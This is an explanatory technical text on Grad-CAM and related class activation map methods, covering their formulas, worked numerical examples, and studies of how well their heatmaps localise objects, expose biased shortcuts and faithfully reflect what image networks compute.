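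Many transformers have an additional class token, which collects information from the patches. It does not correspond to any place in the image, so the user leaves it out of the grid. But if the classifier uses only the class token, the patch tokens have no effect on the score after the last layer, so their gradients and the resulting map are all zero. The user has to take the patch tokens from an earlier point, before the class token last collects information from them.

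Another problem is that tokens often contain negative values, while the feature maps of a convolutional network usually don't. A weight of −0.5 multiplied by a token value of −4 gives +2, so a cell can become bright because a channel is strongly negative there.

A cell's position is also less reliable in a transformer. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that CAM assumes each grid cell roughly represents the part of the image in the same position. It calls this a leap of trust, but considers it reasonable for convolutional networks because they preserve local information. In a transformer, the token for the top left patch can take in information from the bottom right patch after a single layer, so a bright top left cell may reflect either patch.

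In a transformer, tokens exchange information through attention, which determines how much each token takes from every other token. Attention weights are easy to display as a heatmap, but Eshghi and colleagues warn that a token can receive a lot of attention without being important for the final class. They describe a method by Chefer, Gur and Wolf that instead traces relevance backwards through every layer. This method requires access to the model's internals and separate rules for different components of the model.

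### Changing the gradient weights

Grad-CAM++ and LayerCAM still use gradients, but combine them differently. *Grad-CAM++* (Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues, 2017) aims to improve maps for images with several objects of the same class, and maps that cover only part of an object. It traces both problems to Grad-CAM's plain average of the gradients. In its example, three channels have 15, 4 and 2 active cells in a grid of 80, and the gradient is 1 at each active cell and 0 elsewhere. Grad-CAM's weights are 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so the smallest pattern almost disappears.

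Grad-CAM++ uses only positive gradients and gives each position its own coefficient:

$$\alpha_k^c = \sum_i \sum_j \beta_{ij}^{kc} \, \mathrm{ReLU}\left( \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} \right), \qquad \beta_{ij}^{kc} = \frac{1}{2 + \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} \sum_a \sum_b A^k_{ab}}$$

Most implementations use this form, apart from a common factor that scaling removes. If the active cells in the example have a value of 1, the weights become 15/17, 4/6 and 2/4, or about 0.88, 0.67 and 0.50. The smallest pattern is now much more visible. The method still needs only one backward pass.

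Real gradients are usually much smaller than 1, which weakens this effect. Lerma and Lucas computed the coefficients for VGG-16 on 10,000 images and found them usually close to 1/2. With a constant coefficient, the weights in the example return to a ratio of 15 to 4 to 2, and Grad-CAM++ produces practically the same map as Grad-CAM with the negative gradients set to zero. Lerma and Lucas also found coefficients as extreme as −1,398,101 and 559,241, because the denominator can approach zero.

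LayerCAM, from 2021, drops the single weight per channel and multiplies each activation by the positive part of its own gradient:

$$L^c_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\left( \sum_k \mathrm{ReLU}\left( \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} \right) A^k_{ij} \right)$$

LayerCAM was meant to make maps from shallow layers usable. For the edge detector with activations of 3 and gradients of 0.2 and −0.1, it gives 0.6 on the cat and 0 on the dog. A user can merge maps from several layers, so that shallow ones add detail and deep ones help separate the classes. *Few-Shot Hyperspectral Aphid Detection via FastGAN Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) describes the method as particularly effective for small or subtle features.

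LayerCAM takes about as much computation as Grad-CAM for one layer, but the user has to decide which layers to merge and how. It also discards negative gradients, so it leaves out evidence against the class. HiResCAM, a similar method from Draelos and Carin, keeps that evidence.

### Measuring the score without gradients

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Score-CAM*, avoid gradients, which can be noisy or saturated. They enlarge each feature map to the size of the image and use it as a mask, so that the image stays visible where the channel is active and darkens elsewhere. The channel weight is the class score for the masked image minus the score for a blank one:

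$$\alpha_k^c = y^c(x \circ H_k) - y^c(x_b)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $H_k$ is the mask from channel $k$, $\circ$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication and $x_b$ is the blank image, which is black by default.

Score-CAM needs one forward pass per channel, or 512 for the last convolutional layer of VGG-16. Its heatmap also depends on how the masks are designed. Eshghi and colleagues describe several attempts to improve the method. gScoreCAM uses gradients to select the most promising channels, which makes it about eight times faster on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. ScoreCAM++ changes how the masks are scaled, because min-max scaling can blur the distinction between important and unimportant activations.

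Ablation-CAM, from 2020, sets one feature map at a time to zero and measures how much the class score falls:

$$\alpha_k^c = y^c - y^c_{\setminus k}$$

The second term is the score without channel $k$. Measuring the actual drop in score avoids the overestimate in the earlier threshold example. This again takes one pass per channel, although each pass can start at the chosen layer. Ablation-CAM++ saves time by removing channels in groups, but this can smooth away fine details.

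Removing a whole channel also makes the weight depend on the channel's strength. In a network with CAM's final stage, suppose two channels each have a learned weight of 2 but average activations of 3 and 1. Grad-CAM gives them equal weights. Removing the first channel lowers the score by 6, while removing the second lowers it by 2, so Ablation-CAM gives the first three times the weight. It then multiplies that weight by a feature map that is already stronger.

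*Fusion-CAM* (Dekdegue, Garouani and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. It describes gradient maps as noisy and incomplete, and maps from masking as broader but too smooth. The method removes the weakest cells from a Grad-CAM map, combines it with a Score-CAM map, and compares the result with the Score-CAM map pixel by pixel. Where the two values agree, it keeps the higher one, and where they differ, it moves towards their average. Values of 0.8 and 0.8 give 0.8, while 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.58. This reduces some visible defects but still requires all of Score-CAM's forward passes.

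### Comparing similar classes

Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Finer-CAM*, change the question that the map answers. The blue grosbeak and the grandala are both blue birds that differ mainly in the colour of their wings. Grad-CAM produces nearly identical maps for the two classes, because the blue body raises both scores. Finer-CAM subtracts part of the channel weight for a similar class $d$:

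$$\alpha_k^{c,d} = \alpha_k^c - \gamma \, \alpha_k^d$$

The default value of $\gamma$ is 0.6, and $\gamma = 0$ gives ordinary Grad-CAM. If a channel has a weight of 0.5 for both birds, its new weight is 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.2. If its weight is 0.5 for the target bird and 0 for the other, it stays at 0.5. The softmax probability makes a similar comparison, but its strength depends on the model's confidence, while Finer-CAM's strength is fixed.

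By default, the method averages the weights from comparisons with the three most similar classes. This adds very little computation, because it needs only one backward pass from the combined score difference. But the user has to choose suitable classes, and the choice can change the map considerably. For one yellow bird, Grad-CAM highlighted the neck and chest, while comparisons with three other species shifted the emphasis to the wing, the head and the back.

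To test Finer-CAM, Zhang and colleagues hid the 5% of pixels that were brightest in the heatmap and measured how much more confidence the model lost in the target than in the most similar class. On a dataset of 525 bird species, the difference was 0.174 with Grad-CAM and 0.192 with Finer-CAM. This measure favours Finer-CAM, which is designed to find that contrast between classes. In a standard test that hides pixels step by step and tracks only the model's confidence in the target, the two methods scored almost the same (0.079 for Grad-CAM and 0.076 for Finer-CAM, where lower is better).

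### What the variants share

Grad-CAM++, Score-CAM, Ablation-CAM, LayerCAM and Finer-CAM all end with a sum of the same form:

$$L^c_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\left( \sum_k w^c_{k,ij} \, A^k_{ij} \right)$$

In LayerCAM, the weight $w^c_{k,ij}$ varies by position, while the other four methods use the same weight across a whole feature map. All five methods sum the channels into one number per position, so a channel that responds to red and a channel that responds to curves contribute to the same total.

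## What can the heatmap show when the cues lie in different places?

One number per position is enough to locate an object, or to show which of two regions raised the class score. Selvaraju and colleagues tested Grad-CAM mainly on tasks of this kind between 2016 and 2019. Their results are dated because they come from the networks and rival heatmap methods of that time, but Grad-CAM is still best suited to these tasks.

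### Locating and naming objects

In the box test on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Grad-CAM had an error of 56.51% on VGG-16. This was slightly lower than CAM's error and well below those of a method that uses plain pixel gradients (61.12%) and c-MWP (70.92%).

Part of each method's error comes from the classifier, because a misclassified image counts as an error wherever the box is. Among the images that VGG-16 classified correctly, Grad-CAM's box was right for about 62%, compared with about 56% for plain gradients. CAM's altered network misclassifies more images, but CAM's box was right for about 64% of the images that network classified correctly. Grad-CAM's small overall lead over CAM therefore comes from leaving the network intact, since CAM's boxes were, if anything, slightly better.

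The pointing test, in which Grad-CAM also beat c-MWP, checks for false alarms as well. The original test covered only objects that were in the photograph, so it did not penalise a method that marked something for every class, present or not. Selvaraju and colleagues therefore added the option to reject a class, and they report that c-MWP marked arbitrary regions for absent classes.

Grad-CAM maps also worked better than CAM maps as a starting point for training a network to outline objects. In a later version of their paper, Selvaraju and colleagues compared the two on PASCAL VOC 2012, a standard set of photographs with outlined objects. They report an intersection over union (IoU), the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover, of 49.6% with Grad-CAM and 44.6% with CAM.

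Online workers in the study that asked them to name the class behind an explanation saw 90 combinations of photograph and class, and each picture received nine ratings. The study tested deconvolution, an older pixel-level method, as well as guided backpropagation. In the later version of the paper, multiplying the deconvolution image by the heatmap raised the score from 53.33% to 60.37%, close to the score for Guided Grad-CAM. The heatmap probably helped by blanking out the other object, but neither score is far above chance.

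All these tests compare the map with the position of a known object, but the network's evidence may have come from elsewhere. Selvaraju and colleagues examined that separately by comparing their maps with the results of occlusion.

### Two colours on one hydrant

Grad-CAM can also separate parts of a single object. Selvaraju and colleagues applied it to a network that answers questions about photographs. One photograph shows a fire hydrant with a red lower part and a yellow cap, and the question is what colour the hydrant is. The heatmap for the answer "red" covers the lower part, and the heatmap for "yellow" covers the cap. The heatmap for "yellow and red" covers the whole hydrant.

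A map of locations helps with the question about colour because the two colours are on different parts of the hydrant. The map doesn't show whether the answer "yellow" depends on the cap's colour or its shape, since those two cues are in the same place.

In another example, Selvaraju and colleagues asked three versions of such a network whether the person in a photograph of a surfer was riding the waves. Two versions answered "no", and their heatmaps concentrated on the person. The third correctly answered "yes", and its heatmap covered the area around him. Each example is a single photograph, so they show what the heatmaps can do but not how often they do it.

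### Doctors and nurses

A heatmap that separates regions can also expose a spurious cue. Selvaraju and colleagues trained and validated a VGG-16 network, pretrained on ImageNet, on the 250 most relevant pictures each of doctors and nurses from an image search engine. The network did well on the validation pictures but reached only 82% accuracy on a gender-balanced test set, where it misclassified several female doctors as nurses and several male nurses as doctors.

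The heatmaps fell on the face and hair. The researchers concluded that the network had learned a gender stereotype. The search results fitted this explanation, because 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. A network that called every man a doctor and every woman a nurse would be right for 85.5% of such pictures, but for only half of a gender-balanced set.

The researchers then added male nurses and female doctors to the training data and kept the number of pictures per class the same. The retrained network reached 90% on the test set. In the published examples, its heatmaps fell on a nurse's short sleeves and on a doctor's white coat and stethoscope.

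The heatmap highlighted the face and hair instead of the clothes. The researchers took this to mean the model was using gender, although a face also shows age and expression. They also relied on counts of men and women, which a heatmap of a single picture can't show. The higher accuracy after retraining supports their interpretation, but the added pictures may have differed from the old ones in other ways. Selvaraju and colleagues don't report how many heatmaps highlighted faces, and in the later version of their paper they call the experiment a "proof-of-concept".

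Tong and Kagal (2020), in *Investigating Bias in Image Classification using Model Explanations*, repeated the case with controlled data. They trained five AlexNet networks on images of doctors and nurses with different gender ratios and inspected 200 heatmaps for each network. To decide whether a heatmap indicated gender bias, they needed a list of features that included the face, the head, the hair and gender-specific headwear, such as a hijab but not a surgical cap.

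When all the doctors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, 38 of the 200 heatmaps fell on a listed feature. When the genders were balanced, 32 did. A difference this small could easily be chance. The bias was much clearer in the accuracy figures. The fully biased network recognised 81.0% of male doctors but only 62.8% of female doctors, while the balanced network recognised 79.4% and 82.2%.

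The heatmaps became more informative when Tong and Kagal combined them with the networks' errors. In the fully biased network, 19 of the 38 heatmaps on gendered features accompanied a wrong answer, compared with 7 of 32 in the balanced one. AlexNet is a weaker network than VGG-16 and the pictures were different, so Tong and Kagal's result doesn't overturn the original one. But it does mean a few heatmaps on faces are poor evidence of bias without an unbiased network for comparison, which users rarely have.

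Tong and Kagal found Grad-CAM more useful for comparing several suspected cues. They trained another network to distinguish basketball players from volleyball players, using data in which both male players and red jerseys were correlated with basketball. Most of the heatmaps highlighted the jersey and shorts rather than the face or head, and jersey colour also affected the network's accuracy more than the player's gender did.

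*ViG-Bias* (2024) found a similar pattern by measuring how much the heatmap overlapped with outlines of the hair and face, rather than judging by eye. It used a network that classifies hair as blond or not in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. The network should rely on the hair, but the face is a source of spurious cues. On pictures that went against the correlation in the training data, the Grad-CAM regions overlapped significantly more with the face than with the hair.

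### A planted marker

In the doctor case, nobody knew beforehand which cue the network used. Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, describes an exercise in which the cue is known. A small network learns to distinguish cats from automobiles, with 300 training images of each. A second network learns from the same images, except that every automobile image has a white 5-by-5-pixel square in the top left corner.

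Birchfield then counted how often the brightest point of the heatmap fell inside that square, and did the same for a map of plain pixel gradients:

| Training images | Test images | Accuracy | Grad-CAM peak in the corner | Pixel-gradient peak in the corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without marker | Marked | 83.5% | 0% | 0% |
| With marker | Marked | 98.0% | 100% | 96% |
| With marker | Clean | 63.0% | 92% | 56% |

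The network trained without the marker scored 86.5% on clean images, so the marker made little difference to it. The other network relied heavily on the marker, and Grad-CAM located the marker in every marked image.

The 92% on clean images is harder to interpret, because the corner contains no marker in those images. Birchfield takes this to mean that the network still relies on that spot. Grad-CAM applies one weight to each whole feature map, so the corner can be bright only if some filter responds there even without the marker. A user who saw only clean images would learn that something was wrong with the corner, but not that a white square was the cause.

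Birchfield adds that such tools expose a shortcut "only if you know to check". The exercise measured success by counting peaks in a corner chosen beforehand, which is easier than noticing an unexpected cue. It's also a classroom demonstration with one small network, in a book whose preface says an AI model wrote the text.

### Can people use the location?

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested whether heatmaps help people predict a model's answers. In each of three rounds, the 1,150 participants studied five images alongside the model's answers, with or without an explanation, and then predicted its answers for seven new images. The new images came without explanations, so participants had to have learned the model's rule to predict its answers.

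One model distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. After the third round, participants who had seen Grad-CAM heatmaps correctly predicted 84.1% of the model's answers, while those who had seen no explanation predicted 62.9%. Grad-CAM had the highest score of the six methods in the study. A control group that saw maps unrelated to the model scored 61.4%, so a coloured overlay alone was not enough to improve predictions.

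Another model often confused kit foxes with red foxes. People who used Grad-CAM scored 54.1%, while those who had no explanations scored 58.8%, and none of the six methods improved scores significantly. Colin and colleagues suggest that the heatmaps showed people where to look but not what to look for. The methods also helped less when the marked regions of the two classes looked more alike. This supports the explanation but does not prove it, because the comparison covers only three pairs of classes.

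In each case where Grad-CAM succeeded, the competing cues lay in different places. The animal and the snow occupy different pixels, as do the face and the white coat, the cap and the body of the hydrant, and the automobile and the marker. A person who knows what each region contains can therefore infer the cue from the location the heatmap highlights.

Helping people predict what a model will do is different from helping them trust it appropriately. Selvaraju and colleagues showed 54 workers explanations of predictions by AlexNet and the more accurate VGG-16, using only images both networks had classified correctly. On a scale from −2 to +2, the workers rated VGG-16 more reliable by 1.27 points with Guided Grad-CAM and by 1.00 with guided backpropagation. But *HIVE* (2021), a later study of Grad-CAM and three other methods, found that people who saw an explanation tended to believe the model's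 prediction even when it was wrong.

### When the map is on the object

When the cues lie in different places, a heatmap that marks the wrong place is a useful warning. *Deep neural network or dermatologist?* (2019) examined networks that classify skin lesions and found that one of them relied partly on the dark corners of the photographs. The study suggests ignoring a prediction when its map clearly marks a clinically irrelevant region. It adds that a map on the lesion doesn't prove that the network has learned something medically meaningful. The study used little data, which made spurious cues more likely.

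Researchers still use class activation maps to check for shortcuts. *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) calls them suitable for checking whether a model relies on the object or on a shortcut, and bases its training method on them.

*Spatial Supervision Without Attribution Optimization* (2026) provides a counterexample. It proposes using object boxes to improve class activation maps, and tests the resulting networks on pictures of pets after training them on pictures in which species and background were correlated. The paper describes the maps as strongly concentrated. Yet when the backgrounds no longer matched the species, two of the networks were right only 50% to 52% of the time, which is about chance. Swapping the background behind an animal changed about 74% of their answers.

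On a measure of how well the maps locate the object, the two networks scored only 0.235 and 0.503 out of 1. The box guidance may also have made the maps look better without changing the evidence behind the answer. But a large receptive field could produce the same mismatch between map and evidence in an ordinary network, because a cell over the animal can respond to the grass around it. Although the animal and its background lie in different places in the photograph, the network may have mixed information about them by the last convolutional layer.

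## Does the heatmap mark the places the model used?

Faithfulness is the degree to which a heatmap reflects what the network computed, rather than what looks plausible to a person. It is harder to measure than localisation because a person can outline a dog in a photograph but not the places a network used to recognise it. Draelos and Carin therefore reject overlap with the object as a measure of faithfulness. If a network recognises trains by their tracks, a faithful heatmap marks the tracks and gets a poor overlap score.

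### Agreement with occlusion

Selvaraju and colleagues compared their heatmaps with the changes in score caused by occlusion. They measured agreement using rank correlation, which is 1 if positions have the same order of importance in both maps and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

The correlation, averaged over 2,510 images from PASCAL VOC 2007, was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM. It was lower for the other methods, at 0.220 for c-MWP, 0.208 for CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation. Selvaraju and colleagues concluded that Grad-CAM was more faithful than all existing methods.

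Grad-CAM correlated better than these other methods, but 0.254 is still weak. Squaring it shows that the order of positions in one map accounts for roughly 6% of the variation in the other. A user who relied on Grad-CAM to predict which patches matter under occlusion would often be wrong.

Part of the disagreement may come from occlusion itself. Covering one of a cat's eyes may hardly change the score if the other eye is enough to identify the cat, and the edges of the patch can activate filters. CAM's map adds up exactly to the class score in a network with the final stage CAM requires, yet it matched occlusion less well than Grad-CAM's map did, which also suggests that occlusion is an imperfect reference.

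Selvaraju and colleagues also compared Grad-CAM with records of where people looked when they answered questions about photographs. The correlation was 0.136 over 1,374 question-image pairs. This is above chance, but it measures whether the network and people rely on similar places, so it can't show whether the heatmap marks the places the network used.

### Randomising the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, asked whether heatmaps depend on the trained network. An edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness, produces convincing outlines of an object without a network. If a method produces the same heatmap for a trained network and for one with random weights, the heatmap can't explain what the network learned.

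"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" replaced a network's learned weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working back towards the image. In Inception v3, an image network trained on ImageNet, this took 17 steps, and the paper computed new maps after each one. It also randomised single layers while leaving the others intact, and repeated the tests on smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

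Grad-CAM passed because its maps changed. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps stayed practically the same however much of the network was random. For one child's X-ray, guided backpropagation produced virtually indistinguishable maps from a trained network and a completely random one. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* describes both methods as essentially edge detectors. Yet Guided Grad-CAM had the highest correlation with occlusion in Selvaraju and colleagues' comparison.

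In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network has learned no general connection between images and classes, so it performs at chance on new images. Grad-CAM's maps were more disconnected than those for a network trained on the correct labels. Guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit as positive evidence.

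Passing these tests doesn't show that a map marks the right places. If a method computed a perfect heatmap and then shifted it ten pixels to the left, every location would be wrong, but the method would still pass because its output would depend on the weights and labels as much as the perfect map does. The textbook calls the randomisation check a necessary condition that even the most naive explanation method should satisfy.

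Whether Grad-CAM passes also depends on how one compares the maps. One of the measures Adebayo and colleagues used, the structural similarity index, compares local patterns of brightness. By this measure, Grad-CAM's maps for Inception v3 stayed among the most similar to the originals, along with those of the two methods that failed. This may be because enlarged Grad-CAM maps are smooth, so even maps with different peaks have similar local patterns.

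A failure can also be hard to interpret. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) points out that an image from MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, contains nothing except the digit. A random network may respond mainly to the digit, and the correct map for a trained network may also cover it, so the two maps can look alike even if the explanation method works properly.

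To test this, Yona and Greenfeld trained a network to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. On intact digits, the guided backpropagation maps for this network clearly differed from those for a random one. They then added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit image, and trained one network to identify the addition and another to identify the digit. Both reached 99% accuracy, and in the published examples the maps highlighted the relevant object. These results weaken the claim that guided backpropagation maps don't depend on the model. They don't show that Guided Grad-CAM maps do, because Yona and Greenfeld did not test that method.

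Yona and Greenfeld agree that an explanation must depend on the model, but conclude that this may be too weak a requirement to separate good methods from bad ones. Their argument also applies to the red 3 on a black background. An untrained network might also produce a heatmap that falls on the digit, so a heatmap there is weak evidence that the network learned anything useful.

In *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability* (2026), Göller, Amjad and colleagues applied numerical versions of the randomisation test to 90 saved states of three kinds of convolutional network. Grad-CAM's scores were all zero or very small. Low scores are supposed to be good because they mean the maps changed, but the researchers attribute these to a problem with noise in gradient-based methods and consider the scores unsuitable for evaluating Grad-CAM.

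They also removed parts of the images and measured how closely the change in the prediction followed the heatmap. This correlation showed no consistent trend as the networks' accuracy rose from about 10% to 80%, so Grad-CAM maps aren't necessarily more faithful for more accurate classifiers.

### The averaging error

Grad-CAM can mark the wrong place even in a very simple network, because it averages the gradients over each feature map. Take a network with one channel and a 2 by 2 feature map, followed by a single fully connected layer without a bias:

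$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & -1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The layer is linear, so the gradients are simply its weights. The class score is 3 × 2 − 1 × 2 = 4, and each cell contributes its activation multiplied by its own weight:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 6 & -2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Grad-CAM instead uses the average gradient, (3 − 1 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.5, for all four cells:

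$$0.5A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The heatmap shows the two upper cells as equally important, but the upper right cell counts against the class. Setting its activation to zero would raise the score from 4 to 6.

Averaging can also hide evidence. If the two upper gradients were 1 and −3, the average gradient over the map would be −0.5. Every active cell would become negative, and the ReLU would leave the whole heatmap dark, although the upper left cell adds 2 to the score.

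Grad-CAM can even mark a cell that the network does not use. Suppose the lower left cell in the original example also had an activation of 2. Its weight is 0, so it would contribute nothing, but Grad-CAM would make it as bright as the two upper cells.

### HiResCAM

Draelos and Carin designed HiResCAM to avoid this error. It multiplies each activation by its own gradient and only then adds up the channels:

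$$L^c_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\left( \sum_k \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} \, A^k_{ij} \right)$$

In the example, this gives 6 and −2 in the upper row. After the ReLU and scaling, only the upper left cell is bright.

The method comes with a guarantee if the user applies it to the last convolutional layer and exactly one fully connected layer follows. The class score is then

$$y^c = b^c + \sum_k \sum_i \sum_j w^c_{k,ij} \, A^k_{ij}$$

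where $w^c_{k,ij}$ is the weight for one cell of channel $k$ and $b^c$ is the bias. The gradient with respect to that cell is $w^c_{k,ij}$, so the HiResCAM map before the ReLU contains exactly the terms of this sum, grouped by position. Its cells add up to the score minus the bias.

In networks with more fully connected layers, such as VGG-16, the gradients again describe only small changes and this proof no longer holds. Draelos and Carin say that in these networks, neither HiResCAM nor Grad-CAM is guaranteed to mark only relevant locations.

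Grad-CAM, CAM and HiResCAM all give the same map at the last convolutional layer of a network that ends in global average pooling and a single linear layer. Standard ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet models have this structure, so switching from Grad-CAM to HiResCAM at that layer does not change their heatmaps.

Draelos and Carin therefore had to remove the average pooling from a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-121 for their experiments. They tested both models on the 1,449 validation images of PASCAL VOC 2012 and measured the distance between each heatmap and the locations the model used. The average distance for Grad-CAM ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for airplanes, both with the ResNet. For HiResCAM it was always 0.

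HiResCAM's distance from the reference map had to be 0 because both came from the same proof, so the zero isn't an independent finding. The experiment does show that Grad-CAM's map differed from the exact contributions for every class in both networks, but not how often the difference would mislead a user.

Grad-CAM was slightly better than HiResCAM at outlining objects. Its overall IoU was 31.8% versus 29.1% on the ResNet, and 29.4% versus 28.9% on the DenseNet. Draelos and Carin suspect that averaging spreads the heatmap beyond the places the network used, which can help if the network relies on only a small part of an object.

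They also showed online workers 250 pairs of Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps from the ResNet, without naming the methods. For 18 of the 20 classes, the workers more often judged the Grad-CAM map more focused on the object. For dogs, 71% of their answers called the Grad-CAM highlight bigger and 14% called the HiResCAM one bigger. The workers could see the photograph but not the network's calculations, so they could not tell that the larger map was less faithful.

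The difference could matter in medicine. In selected chest scans, Grad-CAM made it look as if a network had predicted lung abnormalities from the heart and the body wall, while HiResCAM marked the lungs. These individual examples don't show how common such errors are.

### A network that cannot see the bottom of the image

In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) tested heatmaps on a version of VGG-16 they built, whose last feature maps have 14 by 14 cells. They permanently set to zero all the weights that connect the bottom nine rows to the next layer. Those rows cannot affect the class score, so a correct heatmap should not highlight them.

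The nine rows make up 64% of the grid, but a smaller part of the image has no effect on the network's output, because cells in the upper rows have large receptive fields that extend further down. Taimeskhanov and colleagues traced these fields back to the pixels and found that only the bottom 54 of the 224 pixel rows, or 24% of the image, have no influence.

The network still worked reasonably well. It gave the right answer for 66.5% of the ImageNet validation images, compared with 71.5% for the same network without the block. With five guesses, the figures were 87.0% and 90.4%.

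They also proved a result for a simpler network with one convolutional layer, max pooling and one linear layer, which has no connection to the lower half of its feature maps. If the weights are random, as they are before training, the expected value of the Grad-CAM map before scaling has a lower bound:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[L_{ij}\right] \;\geq\; \frac{V-20}{\sqrt{V}} \, \sqrt{\frac{h'w'}{16\pi}} \; \frac{\tau^2}{hw} \, \lVert m \rVert$$

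Here $V$ is the number of filters, $h \times w$ is the size of a feature map before pooling, $h' \times w'$ is its size after pooling, and $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the random weights. The last factor, $\lVert m \rVert$, is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values in the patch that the filter covers. With more than 20 filters, the bound is positive wherever this patch is not completely black, including in the half that the network does not use. In an example with a handwritten digit, Grad-CAM marked part of the digit in that half.

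The result is limited because it describes an average over many sets of random weights. Positive and negative weights are equally likely, so the weighted sum at an active cell should be positive in only about half of the cases. The average is positive because the ReLU sets negative sums to zero, so they don't cancel the positive ones. The proof also covers only untrained networks, so the experiment with the trained VGG-16 is stronger evidence about practical use.

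For that experiment, Taimeskhanov and colleagues made 100 images that each combined two photographs of the same kind of animal, one above the boundary and one below it. They made another 100 with an AI image generator, again with one animal in the visible part and one in the unseen part.

Each heatmap's score is the strength in the unseen part as a percentage of the strength of the whole map, where strength is the square root of the sum of the squared values. The correct score is 0, and a map that was equally bright everywhere would score about 49. Grad-CAM scored 22.7 on the combined photographs and 21.6 on the generated images, so it marked the unseen part less strongly than the rest but still clearly.

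Other methods that use one weight per channel had the same problem. On the combined photographs, Grad-CAM++ scored 28.8, Ablation-CAM 21.0 and Score-CAM 19.9. Replacing the gradient with a measured change in the class score, as Ablation-CAM and Score-CAM do, doesn't solve the problem. A channel that responds to fur in the visible animal gets a high weight, which also brightens the fur of the animal below.

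HiResCAM scored 0.0 on both sets because the gradients in the bottom nine rows are zero. But its maps were blank over 61% of the image, although only 24% of the image was unable to affect the network's score. The other 37% contained pixels that could affect it through the receptive fields of higher cells. HiResCAM's guarantee applies only to cells in the last convolutional layer, so the pixels beneath a dark cell may still have affected the network's score.

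The researchers designed the experiment to provoke the error. They used a network with such a block, which few networks have, and placed a second animal exactly where it would activate the filters. A network with global average pooling couldn't have this fault, because the pooling gives every cell of a channel the same weight. The test shows that Grad-CAM can mark places a realistic network cannot use, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in ordinary networks.

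### Deletion and insertion tests

Most networks have no built-in blind spot, so researchers test heatmaps by changing the image and measuring the effect. In a deletion test, they remove parts of the image in the order the heatmap ranks them, starting with the most important, and record the network's confidence in the class after each step. If the heatmap marks the places the network used, the confidence should fall quickly.

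The score is the area under the confidence curve, and lower is better. Suppose a researcher removes an image in four equal parts, in the order one heatmap gives, and the confidence goes from 0.9 to 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The area is about 0.28. If another heatmap gives a different order and the confidence goes from 0.9 to 0.8, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, the area is about 0.58, so the first heatmap has the better score.

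An insertion test instead starts with an empty image and restores first the parts that the heatmap marks as most important. The model's confidence should then rise quickly, so a larger area under the confidence curve is better.

Both tests require choosing what to put in place of the removed parts. A black square still gives the network information, and an image full of black squares may look unlike anything in the training data. The network's confidence can then fall because the image is unfamiliar, even if the removed parts were unimportant.

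Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, measured how much this decision matters. They tested seven explanation methods on 116 breast MRI scans, using a vision transformer that classifies each scan as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They removed patches by filling them with black, white or the lowest intensity in the image, and also by attention masking, which prevents the transformer from using a patch without changing the image.

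The deletion scores below include Gradient Attention Rollout, a method for transformers that combines attention with gradients. "Random" means removing the patches in random order.

| Replacement | Random | Grad-CAM | Gradient Attention Rollout | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.346 | 0.358 |
| Lowest intensity | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.327 | 0.388 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.342 | 0.383 |
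| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.417 |

With black patches, the heatmaps were hardly better than a random order, and HiResCAM was slightly worse. With attention masking, all three methods were clearly better than random. Someone who tested the heatmaps only with black patches might therefore conclude that they were useless.

The best method also changed with the protocol. With attention masking, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout tied on deletion. Grad-CAM did better on insertion (0.637 compared with 0.621), but Gradient Attention Rollout did better when the researchers counted only the first 30% of the deletion steps (0.110 compared with 0.117, where lower is better). Poolpol and colleagues conclude that rankings depend strongly on the protocol. But the two methods' confidence intervals overlap in every comparison, so some of the changes in which method ranked first may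 be due to chance. The shrinking gap between the heatmaps and a random order is clearer evidence for their conclusion.

HiResCAM did worse than Grad-CAM in all these tests. Its guarantee applies to convolutional networks with one final layer, not to transformers, so the results don't contradict it. But they mean a user can't assume HiResCAM is more faithful in every model. The study was limited to one transformer, which classified only 57% of the test scans correctly.

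Another approach is to retrain the network on images with the marked parts removed, so that it is used to the gaps. Poolpol and colleagues cite a benchmark in which Hooker and colleagues did this and found that several explanation methods performed about as well as a random ranking. But retraining produces a different network, which may learn to use evidence that the original one ignored.

### Better localisation without better faithfulness

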